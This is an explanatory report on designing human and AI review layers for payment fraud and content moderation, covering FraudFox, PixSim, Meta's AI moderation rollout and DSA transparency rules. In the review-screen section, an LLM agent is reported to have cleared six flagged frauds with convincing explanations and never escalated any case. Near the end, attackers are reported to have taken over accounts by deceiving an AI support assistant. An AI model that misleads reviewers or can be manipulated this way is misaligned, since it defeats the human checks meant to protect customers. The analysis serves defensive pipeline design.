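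In a small study by Ren and colleagues, experienced loan reviewers found real signs of forgery in only 14 of 132 judgements, and this is still the most direct evidence on human reviewers. A bank should therefore confirm at least one fact with a source the applicant doesn't control, such as the employer or the office that issued the document. The bank can also keep payment limits low until a new account has some history, which caps the loss from forgeries that pass every check.

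### How FraudFox blends risk scores

The router then needs a fraud probability for each payment and a threshold to compare it with. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. It starts from several existing risk scores, x₁ to x_k, and blends them with logistic regression:

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k))

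The weights w determine how much each score counts. Whenever the shop learns how an order turned out, an extended Kalman filter, a method for updating estimates as data arrive, adjusts them:

new weights = old weights + a · K · (outcome − predicted probability)

The outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order. K is larger when the filter's current weights are more uncertain, and a sets how much the new case should count. If an order with a predicted probability of 0.1 turns out to be fraudulent, the error is 0.9, and the filter increases the weights on the scores that were high for that order.

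Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system until they find orders that just pass, so that fraud gathers right below the decision line. FraudFox therefore gives cases near the line extra weight:

weight of a case = β · e^(−αD)

D is the case's distance from the line, and the designer tries different values of α and β. With β = 1 and α = 10, for example, a case 0.01 from the line has a weight of 0.90 and one 0.30 away has 0.05, so the near case counts 18 times as much. FraudFox also gives recent cases more weight, so that old fraud patterns have less influence.

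Each setting of α and β, combined with a ratio of fraudulent to honest training examples, produces a slightly different model. The system keeps a model only if no other model does better on both the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation. When staffing changes, a manager can pick another model from this set without waiting for a new one.

Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in fraud losses after Amazon began using FraudFox, but they do not quantify it. They also ran a synthetic test in which one good score and one useless score swapped roles partway through. FraudFox recovered from the swap, and did so faster when it discounted old data.

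The extra weight near the line could be a problem if an attacker finds a way to push scores close to zero, because those frauds would be far from the line and FraudFox would learn least from them. An operator that copies the method should exempt frauds found in random audits from the distance weighting. It should also recalibrate the scores, because changing the ratio of fraudulent to honest examples distorts the probabilities the threshold relies on.

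### A threshold that depends on order value

FraudFox's threshold comes from a table of profits and losses. Let v be the value of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the value lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer.

| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | gain v · m | lose v · d |
| Investigate | lose c + f | lose c |

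If s is the probability of fraud, passing the order earns (1 − s) · vm − s · vd on average. Investigating it costs c whatever the order turns out to be, plus f if the customer is honest, so the average result is −c − (1 − s) · f. Passing is better when

(1 − s) · vm − s · vd > −c − (1 − s) · f

Collecting the terms in s gives the threshold:

s < (vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f)

(One line in the paper's main text charges c twice for fraudulent orders. The appendix charges it once and arrives at this result.)

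With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of $5 and a friction cost of $20, the threshold for a $500 order is (50 + 25) / (500 + 20), or about 14%. For a $50 order, it is (5 + 25) / (50 + 20), or about 43%. The shop investigates a large order at a much lower level of suspicion because it has more to lose.

These thresholds are far above the 0.75% at which human review of a payment became worthwhile in the earlier routing example. The main reason is that FraudFox's table treats an investigation almost like a refusal. Every honest customer suffers the friction, and the shop never earns its margin on an investigated order. Changing only that assumption moves the threshold a long way:

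| What happens to honest orders under investigation | Threshold for $500 | Threshold for $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All suffer friction and the shop loses the sale | 14.4% | 42.9% |
| All suffer friction but the sale goes through | 5.3% | 38.5% |
| 1% suffer friction and a lost sale, the rest notice nothing | 1.3% | 11.6% |

A designer should find out how a review affects an honest customer before copying the formula. The formula also assumes that investigators catch every fraud. If they catch only 55%, an investigation is worth less, and the first threshold for a $500 order rises from 14% to about 24%.

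Banks need a different loss figure from shops. For UK scams, the sending and receiving firms share liability for reimbursing the victim (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). If a bank bears half the loss and ignores the rest, it will require roughly twice the probability of fraud before it pays for a review, so it will let through some scams that would be worth reviewing if it counted the whole loss.

### Splitting a theft into small orders

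A threshold that depends on order value gives thieves a reason to place small orders. Suppose a thief's orders each score 40%. The shop would investigate a single $500 order but pass ten $50 orders, losing the same $450 of goods in total. With these costs, it would pass any order below $5.56 even if it were certain the order was fraudulent, because an investigation costs more than the goods.

This makes sense for an isolated order but not for a series. The shop can fix much of the problem by setting v to the recent total for the same card, device or delivery address. The thief's first $50 order would still pass, but the second would bring the total to $100, where the threshold is 29%, and the shop would investigate. To take $500, the thief would need ten sets of details that the shop can't link. Some fraud rings have that many, so small orders should remain in the random audit.

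Most card frauds are already small. UK cases in which criminals used stolen card details remotely rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. A lenient rule for small orders would therefore apply to a lot of fraud. The trend isn't evidence that thieves are dodging value thresholds, because UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to stronger customer authentication.

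### What to put on the reviewer's screen

When a payment reaches a human reviewer, the screen should show the facts that made it suspicious, such as a new device or a week-old receiving account, but not the model's verdict. If the customer has confirmed the payment, the screen should show that too, with a note that a scammer may have coached them.

Some companies want an AI agent to prepare the case first. This is appealing because false alarms take up about 27% of the hours of financial-crime teams, according to an industry estimate cited by Sharma (2026) in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*. Sharma gave an agent built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B 60 doubtful payments from a synthetic dataset, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up transaction details, the classifier's score and reasons, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It was right on 39 payments, while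 a rule that called a payment fraud whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right on 43.

The agent and the classifier disagreed on eight payments. Each time, the classifier had flagged the payment and the agent cleared it with a coherent explanation, usually that the payment was more like a known honest one than a known fraud. Six of the eight were fraudulent. The agent could have passed any case to a person but never did.

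A six-to-two split could easily be chance, and newer models may do better. Still, anyone who trusted those explanations would have released six frauds that the classifier had caught. An agent can usefully collect the evidence, but reviewers should record their own verdict before they read its conclusion, as with any other model output.

### How analyst capacity matters by type of fraud

Instant payments leave very little time for review. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, in which banks cannot reverse a completed payment. In 2025, the official recovery process returned only about 9% of the money in accepted claims. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst reaches it in time.

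DeCCaF works with daily quotas, but here every alert has a deadline. The simulation compares a fixed rule with a queue-aware rule. The fixed rule blocks the highest-scoring payments and sends the next highest to analysts, however long the queue is. The queue-aware rule sends analysts fewer payments as the queue grows.

| | Fixed rule, six analysts | Fixed rule, three analysts | Queue-aware rule, six analysts | Queue-aware rule, three analysts |
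|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expire without review | 2% | 77% | 1% | 12% |
| Stolen value stopped before it left the victim's account | 57% | 24% | 52% | 40% |
| Stolen value lost in the end | 12% | 32% | 22% | 31% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule loses less money. With three, the two rules lose about the same, but the queue-aware rule stops far more money before it leaves the victim's account. That figure, in the middle row, matters most to a single bank, because the final losses also reflect money frozen later, as thieves try to pass it on, and the simulation assumes every bank in the country applies the same rule.

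Scheduling also made a large difference. When the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when payments arrive cut this to 2%.

The simulated analysts catch 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which someone manipulates the customer. They catch 50% of false refund requests and 60% of payments diverted by a swapped QR code. They also wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate alerts. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed these rates, along with a median review time of six minutes and the mix of frauds. They reason that a takeover leaves clues such as an unfamiliar device, while a scam victim authorises the payment.

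Under these assumptions, if alerts of every type are equally likely to expire and 77% do, analysts would stop about 20% of the takeovers and 13% of the scams sent to them. If only 2% expired, they would stop 83% of the takeovers and 54% of the scams. More staff would therefore help with both, but even a fully staffed team would miss nearly half of the scams it reviewed. Better evidence about the receiving account could help catch more of those scams than another analyst would.

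Like the test of DeCCaF, the simulation can't show whether analysts and models miss the same frauds. Its loss figures are also optimistic. With a weaker scoring model, the fixed rule reduced losses by only about a quarter compared with letting every payment through.

### A daily budget of 2,000 reviews

The table below gives a complete budget for the running example. To free reviews for audits, the operator can automatically block the most suspicious cases and approve small, mildly suspicious ones. The numbers of bad cases in the first two rows are assumptions that an operator would have to check against its own data.

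| Group | Cases a day | Bad cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 300 | 285 | Block, with a quick appeal |
| Small payments just above the old cutoff, about $50 each | 300 | 6 | Approve, with a limit on linked totals |
| Other flagged cases | 1,400 | 184 | Send to a person |
| Unflagged cases | 98,000 | 25 | Approve |

The 2,000 reviews then divide as follows:

| Type of review | Reviews a day |
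|---|---|
| Deferred cases | 1,400 |
| Random audits of auto-cleared cases | 490 |
| Blind second reviews | 110 |
| Total | 2,000 |

If people miss 20% of the bad cases in their queue, the pipeline now misses about 68 bad cases a day instead of 120. Most of the improvement comes from no longer letting people overrule the model on the 300 most suspicious cases, but this also blocks 15 honest customers until they appeal. The improvement is smaller if those cases were easy for people. If people would have missed only 10% of them, and their overall miss rate was still 20%, the pipeline would now miss about 95 bad cases a day.

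Adding scams would make the human queue less reliable. If 60 of its 184 bad cases were scams and people caught scams at PixSim's assumed rate, they would miss 27 of the 60 rather than 12.

The operator should allocate the 490 audits by payment value, as in the earlier audit-game example, with about 117 for the $2,000 payments and 373 for the rest. That split limited an attacker's average take to about $85,000. If the operator can tolerate only $50,000 per attack, it would need about 835 audits a day, so it would have to hire more reviewers or defer fewer cases.

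The 110 second reviews have three uses:

1. Eighty-five go to deferred cases that the first reviewer approved, before the money leaves if the bank can hold it. About 3% of these approvals are bad, so the sample should contain two or three frauds a day.
2. Fifteen go to automatically blocked payments picked at random. Staff contact the customers to find out how many blocks were wrong.
3. Ten go to old frauds mixed into the live queue as planted cases, five that the model cleared and five that it caught. At that rate, people would have reviewed 100 known model misses in about three weeks.

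PixSim's assumed review times average a little over seven minutes, so 2,000 reviews would take about 240 hours, or seven hours of reviewing for each of 34 people. This leaves no spare capacity for a surge, so the operator still needs the borrowed staff and protected audit time described earlier.

The operator should calculate the conditional failure rate separately for stolen cards, hijacked accounts, refund claims and scams. It should use recent audits to decide which score bands the model may keep clearing, as in freshness-constrained audit capacity. Scams will take longest to measure because victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what happened. A month with few disputes is therefore weak evidence that few scams got through.

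When the four-arm test covers scams, the testers who attack the human reviewers should play coached customers, with a prepared answer for each question the bank normally asks. If reviewers release most of the testers' payments after calling them, the bank should stop counting the call as a second layer of protection against scams and require evidence about the receiving account before releasing the money.

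## Working through the design for content moderation

Platforms need ways other than complaints to find what both human and AI reviewers miss. If a hateful post or a scam advertisement stays up, the platform may receive no complaints, since whoever posted it won't object and most viewers scroll past. A bank, by contrast, eventually learns about most stolen-card payments because cardholders dispute them.

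### How platforms route posts

A large platform typically checks posts in six ways:

1. Matching. Software compares a new post with a list of material that staff have already confirmed as violating, such as known terrorist videos, and removes copies.
2. Classifiers. Small, fast models score every post against each policy.
3. Language models. A slower model reads the post and the written policy, then gives a verdict.
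4. Human queues. Reviewers decide the posts that the earlier checks left unsettled.
5. User reports. Viewers point out posts that the platform left up.
6. Appeals. Users contest the platform's decisions.

*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a case that went through several of these steps. In 2023, a Pakistani politician called in parliament for public officials, including himself, to be hanged, and a news outlet posted the video on Facebook. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times. Two human reviewers then disagreed about it, a team of policy experts decided that it broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's hardest decisions, agreed with the experts. The later flags probably added little to the first few, because the same systems were processing the same words, but the second reviewer added more information by disagreeing with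 the first.

User reports are the most independent sign that a post may break the rules. A viewer hasn't seen the model's score, probably hasn't read the policy and may know the people involved. But a report only prompts a decision, and if the platform sends the post back to the model that approved it, the model will probably approve it again. Reports also depend on who sees the post, and members of a group that enjoys hateful jokes are unlikely to report them.

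The other checks have more in common:

| Check | What it adds | What can tie it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Reliable recognition of copies | Past reviewers' mistakes about what belongs on the list |
| Classifier | A look at every post | Labels from past reviews |
| Language model | Some grasp of context | The written policy and labels from past reviews |
| Human reviewers | Knowledge of local events and speech | The written policy |
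| User reports | An objection from someone who saw the post | The model or person that decides the report |
| Appeals | The user's explanation | The model or person that decides the appeal |

The written policy can mislead people and language models alike. If the advertising rules ban promises of guaranteed profits but don't mention free trading courses, both would approve an ad for a free course from a scammer who makes the promise later in a private chat.

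### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of around 80 languages.

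In early tests described in the announcement, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third used a new location, a changed password and profile edits to detect an account takeover, though each of these signs looked harmless to a person.

These results are good evidence that models catch violations people miss. They don't measure how often people would catch violations the model misses, which the operator needs to know once a model decides cases alone.

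By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. For some types of content, the share was due to reach 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, notes that the change covers advertisements as well as posts. That headline goes further than the other accounts, which give 90% as a share of requests for some types of content, not of staff.

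Insiders told the Financial Times that the main purpose of Meta's AI moderation rollout was to save billions of dollars, which Meta denies. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. heise online reports that critics inside the company considered its performance measures insufficient, which Meta also rejects.

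Both outlets report that Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, and heise online specifies that these were decisions on appeals. Appeal decisions are probably better labels than first decisions, because someone looked at the case again, but the model can still learn the appeal reviewers' blind spots.

In November, Meta staff gave The Guardian a bleaker account. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that it had become harder for users to get wrong decisions fixed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

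Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. It also said that people can appeal. The staff accounts are anonymous and don't include error rates, so they don't disprove Meta's averages, and both could be true.

### What the averages leave open

Suppose people find 700 of 1,000 violating posts. A model that finds 10% more finds 770 and misses 230. People might have caught all 230 of those, or none:

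| How people's misses overlap with the model's | Of the model's 230 misses, people would catch | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 230 | 0 |
| Independent | 161 | 69 |
| As much overlap as possible | 0 | 230 |

Meta's published averages are consistent with every row. Replacing people with the model loses nothing in the last row, but in the first row it gives up the chance to stop every violation. Even in the middle row, human review helps only if people see the posts. If they reviewed a random tenth of them, they would stop about 16 of the 161.

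An overall average can also hide worse results in less-used languages. Suppose human reviewers make 800 mistakes in the platform's most-used languages and 200 in the rest, while a model makes 600 and 270. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 35% more in the less-used languages. This pattern would fit both Meta's figure and its employees' complaints, but Meta hasn't published the breakdown by language needed to check.

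Human review may also be hardest to replace in small languages. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of platform decisions in the EU, found that automated moderation was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, while manual moderation was often slower but more specific to particular countries. This is a correlation, and it may arise only because platforms send local questions to people.

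Measuring joint failures also depends on whose verdicts count as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers' verdicts serve as the correct answers, the test will count no joint failures, because it never marks the reviewers wrong. Meta also applies the same Community Standards whether a person or an AI system decides. This is fair to users, but it means a better test score can't reveal a gap in the standards.

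Meta could settle the question with a blind review of posts the model has cleared, checking the results against outside evidence. It would have to use its current reviewers, because a team that has lost half its staff may miss more than the people in the original comparison did.

When a language model takes over a queue from human reviewers, it may still correct some errors made by the classifier that filled the queue, because the two work differently. But models tend to share more errors with one another than with people, so the operator should measure how many of the classifier's errors the language model corrects before removing the human reviewers.

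### Appeals as a second layer

For wrongful removals, an appeal can work well as a second layer, because the user has a reason to ask and may supply missing context. How much it corrects depends on two shares:

share of wrong removals corrected = share that users appeal · share of those that the platform reverses

If users appeal 40% of wrong removals and the platform reverses 80% of those, it corrects 32% of all wrong removals. A platform that reports only the 80% makes appeals look much more effective than they are. If the model that removed the post also decides the appeal, the reversal rate will probably fall.

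Authors' appeals don't catch harmful posts that stay up. Under EU law, people who reported such a post can contest the platform's decision, but someone has to notice the post and care enough to pursue it.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, receives both kinds of complaint. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. It decided another 7,378 disputes in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so those decisions aren't evidence of whether the platform was right.

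| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |
| Restricted goods, such as drugs | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |

Users and campaign groups chose which cases to send, so these aren't error rates for the platforms, but they are still useful for finding weak spots. In disputes about restricted goods, the clear problem was wrongful removal. For scams, the platforms made many errors in both directions, so moving a threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

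The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that automatic filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. This fits the staff accounts of problems in languages other than English, although a high rate is to be expected from a group that looks for bad cases.

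The Centre's decisions aren't binding, so it can't stop a post itself. Three groups that reported hate speech, including digiQ, received decisions in more than 1,000 cases, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Decisions take 65 days on average. For a pipeline designer, the Centre is more useful as a source of outside verdicts than as protection against harm. A platform could use those verdicts to help estimate joint failures, as banks do with chargebacks.

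### What EU law requires of people and error rates

Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A platform can still use a model to help decide complaints.

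That wording offers limited protection. It applies to complaints, so a model can still make the first decision alone, and it doesn't require the supervisor to judge the case before seeing the model's answer. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour might satisfy an auditor without catching many errors. Vargas Penagos lists several reasons for involving people, including dignity, accountability and correcting errors, but a person whose job is to explain decisions to users may do it well without ever finding a missed violation.

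Article 15 requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and how many complaints led them to reverse a decision, according to Prighter. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes the first reports in a common format, due in late February 2026. The largest platforms must publish twice a year and most others once. The common format makes it easier to compare platforms on particular problems, including scams and fraud, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*.

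Comparing a platform's own layers is harder. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, has separate files for notices from users, appeals, automated moderation and staff. Even accurate totals for each layer can't show how often two layers fail on the same post. A regulator would have to ask for both layers' verdicts on the same sample of posts to find out.

Meta publishes a global figure for enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta also said in 2025 that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. With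 hundreds of billions of posts, that limit would allow at least 200 million wrong removals.

Precision doesn't count violations that stay up, so a platform can raise it by removing only the most obvious cases. Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar cited in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. The periods and regions don't match well enough to show that this raised Instagram's precision, but the cut is a good reason to also ask for the number of missed violations.

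A high share of proactive removals has the same limitation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. If Meta had missed another 159 million, that share would still be 92%, but Meta would have caught only 46% of all scam ads before a report.

Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content, includes content the platform missed, but it depends on who labels the sample. In late 2025, Meta's estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed reviewers' training and procedures. The estimate for Facebook later fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement.

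That may be right, but Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, the estimate may be too low. Human reviewers should keep labelling part of the sample, using the same instructions as before, so that a change of labeller isn't mistaken for a change in content.

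### Applying the steps to scam advertisements

Scam ads suit a careful review pipeline because a platform can hold an ad before anyone sees it and knows who is paying for it. Suppose that each day a platform receives 100,000 new or edited ads, 500 of them scams, and its team can do 2,000 reviews. All numbers in this example are invented.

The first step is to find evidence that the scammer doesn't control. In one of Meta's tests, an AI system identified a fake sporting-goods shop from its copied logo, very low prices and suspicious web address. A scammer who learns this can raise the prices and buy a more convincing address. Company registers, the account of any celebrity the scam names and fraud reports from banks are harder to manipulate.

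A scam ad can link to a site that shows a harmless page to the platform's computers and the real one to customers. If the model and the reviewer both open the page from the office network, they will both approve the ad, even if they judge ads differently. Reviewers should load the page through ordinary home and mobile connections.

Verifying advertisers also helps. Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad income by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*. But scammers can steal a verified account. Hutchinson describes how attackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by deceiving Meta's AI support assistant. A platform should therefore treat an account as new when its password, owner or payment card changes.

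The platform can then route its ads like this:

| Group | Ads a day | Scams | Decision | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of confirmed scam ads | 160 | 158 | Block automatically, with an appeal | None |
| Investments, loans, cures and celebrity endorsements from new or changed accounts | 1,000 | 120 | Hold until the model and a person have both reviewed the ad, and either can block it | 1,000 |
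| Other ads that the model flags | 400 | 180 | Hold until a person decides | 400 |
| All other ads | 98,440 | 42 | Approve with a limit on views | 250 random audits |

The remaining 350 reviews go to user reports (250), appeals (60) and planted ads (40).

In the group with two reviews, suppose the model misses 24 of the 120 scams and people would miss 30. If people miss half of the 24 that the model misses, 12 scams get through and the other 12 are stopped. The 1,000 reviews cost $3 each, so stopping those 12 costs $3,000, or $250 per scam. That is expensive, but one scam ad can reach thousands of people.

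The double review helps much more when scammers attack the model. If they found a trick that made it miss 90% of these ads, the model alone would approve 108 scams a day. With a human reviewer as well, at most 30 would get through, as long as the trick didn't affect people.

Human reviewers who miss 20% of scams would let through 36 among the ads that only a person decides on. The platform approves another 42 without holding them. In total, the pipeline lets through 90 of the 500 scams at first, and the limit on views gives the platform time to find some of them.

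Users may report a scam before the ad reaches that limit. If each viewer reports it with probability r, the chance of at least one report after n views is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one viewer in 2,000 reports the ad, the chance of at least one report is about 39% after 1,000 views and 92% after 5,000. A limit of 5,000 views looks sensible at that reporting rate, but if only one viewer in 20,000 reports a more convincing ad, the chance after 5,000 views is just 22%. Ads that fool the model and the reviewers may well fool viewers too, so reports are least dependable for the scams that matter most here. The platform still needs random audits before it raises the limit.

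A person should rule on the reports without being told that the model approved the ad. Competitors may report honest ads to get them taken down, so the platform should count linked accounts as one reporter and give more weight to people whose past reports were right.

This design also wrongly blocks more ads. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of the good ads in the double-review group, and people wrongly block 2% of the good ads in both that group and the other flagged group. Including two false matches, the pipeline would block about 67 good ads a day, and about 86% of its blocks would be correct. The design therefore includes a quick appeal to a second person, and the platform should refund or extend the campaigns it delayed by mistake.

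### Measurements that would show whether it works

The most important figure is the share of scams cleared by the model that people also clear. The double-review group supplies both verdicts every day, but the platform has to be careful about how it confirms which ads were scams. Blocked ads never run, so victims never complain about them. If the platform relied on complaints alone, it would therefore seem that people missed every scam the model missed. Relying only on the human reviewers' verdicts would make it seem that people caught them all.

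The platform therefore needs a separate investigation team to check a random sample of ads from both groups, including those that nobody complained about. It can try to buy the product, contact the supposed company and ask banks whether customers have reported losses. If the team confirms 200 scams that the model cleared and people cleared 100 of them, the rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. (This assumes that every scam had the same chance of selection.)

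Whether 57% is acceptable depends on how much stopping a scam ad is worth. If it is worth $500, the double review has to stop six more scams a day than the model alone to cover its $3,000 daily cost, ignoring the cost of wrong blocks. The model misses 24 scams a day, so the double review covers its cost as long as people miss no more than 75% of those. If the upper end of the interval rose above 75%, the platform should look for better evidence or different reviewers before paying for more reviews of the same kind.

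The platform should track four other figures:

- Views of scam ads that got through. At a uniform rate, 250 audits a day would include a scam only about every nine days. If 5,000 of the approved ads come from new or changed accounts and contain 25 of the 42 scams, spending 200 audits there would include about one a day. The other 50 keep watch for attacks from old accounts.
- Correct reports that reviewers reject. A second person should recheck a random sample of rejected reports, because ordinary appeals will reveal only the cases that a reporter pursues.
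- Honest ads blocked. Appeals give a minimum, so staff should also investigate a random sample of blocks that nobody contested.
- The transfer rate, measured with the four-arm test. Testers need access to realistic websites, since an attack that shows reviewers a harmless page won't appear in a test that uses only pictures of ads.

The platform should break down each figure by language. If investigators confirm only three missed scams a week in Slovak, collecting 200 will take over a year, so the platform should have Slovak speakers write test ads in the meantime. It should also check what the reviewer reads. If an English speaker reviews a Slovak ad through a machine translation, a mistranslation can mislead even a careful reviewer. If the platform has nobody who reads the language, it should hold high-risk ads until it finds someone, even if the model is confident that the ads are safe.
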